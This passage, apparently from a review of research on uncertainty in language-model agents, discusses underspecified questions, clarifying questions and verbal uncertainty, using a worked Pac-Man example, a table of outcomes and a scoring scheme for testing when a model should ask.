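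They propose studying three other things. The first is underspecification, when the user leaves out information or makes the task unclear. The second is interactive learning, in which the agent asks questions to fill those gaps. The third is how an agent can express uncertainty in words, for example by explaining what it is unsure about and what would help, instead of giving only a number.

The Pac-Man question shows why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose half of the people who ask it want the total number of levels and half want the number before the difficulty levels off. A model has a 90% chance of knowing each figure, and can ask the user which they mean or look the figures up:

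| What the model does | Chance of giving the figure the user wants |
|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 45% |
| Looks up the figures | 50% |
| Asks the user | 90% |
| Does both | 100% |

A single confidence of 45% would not tell the model that asking is worth far more than searching.

The old categories arguably still work if one names the source of new information, as Bickford Smith and colleagues do. Most of the uncertainty here is reducible if that source is the user's reply, but not if it is a reference book. Tomov and colleagues add that clarification can't remove all ambiguity, because some questions have several right answers however precisely the user words them. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the traditional categories and numerical estimates remain useful in some areas.

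A tester can also apply predictive error to the whole conversation. Suppose a model earns one point for giving the user the right figure and loses 0.1 for each clarifying question, because answering it takes up the user's time. For the Pac-Man question, asking raises the expected score from 0.45 to 0.8. If the user asks how many lines a sonnet has, a model with a 99% chance of knowing the answer would lower its expected score from 0.99 to 0.89 by asking what the user meant. A test with only ambiguous questions would reward a model for asking every time, so the tester needs to include clear questions too.
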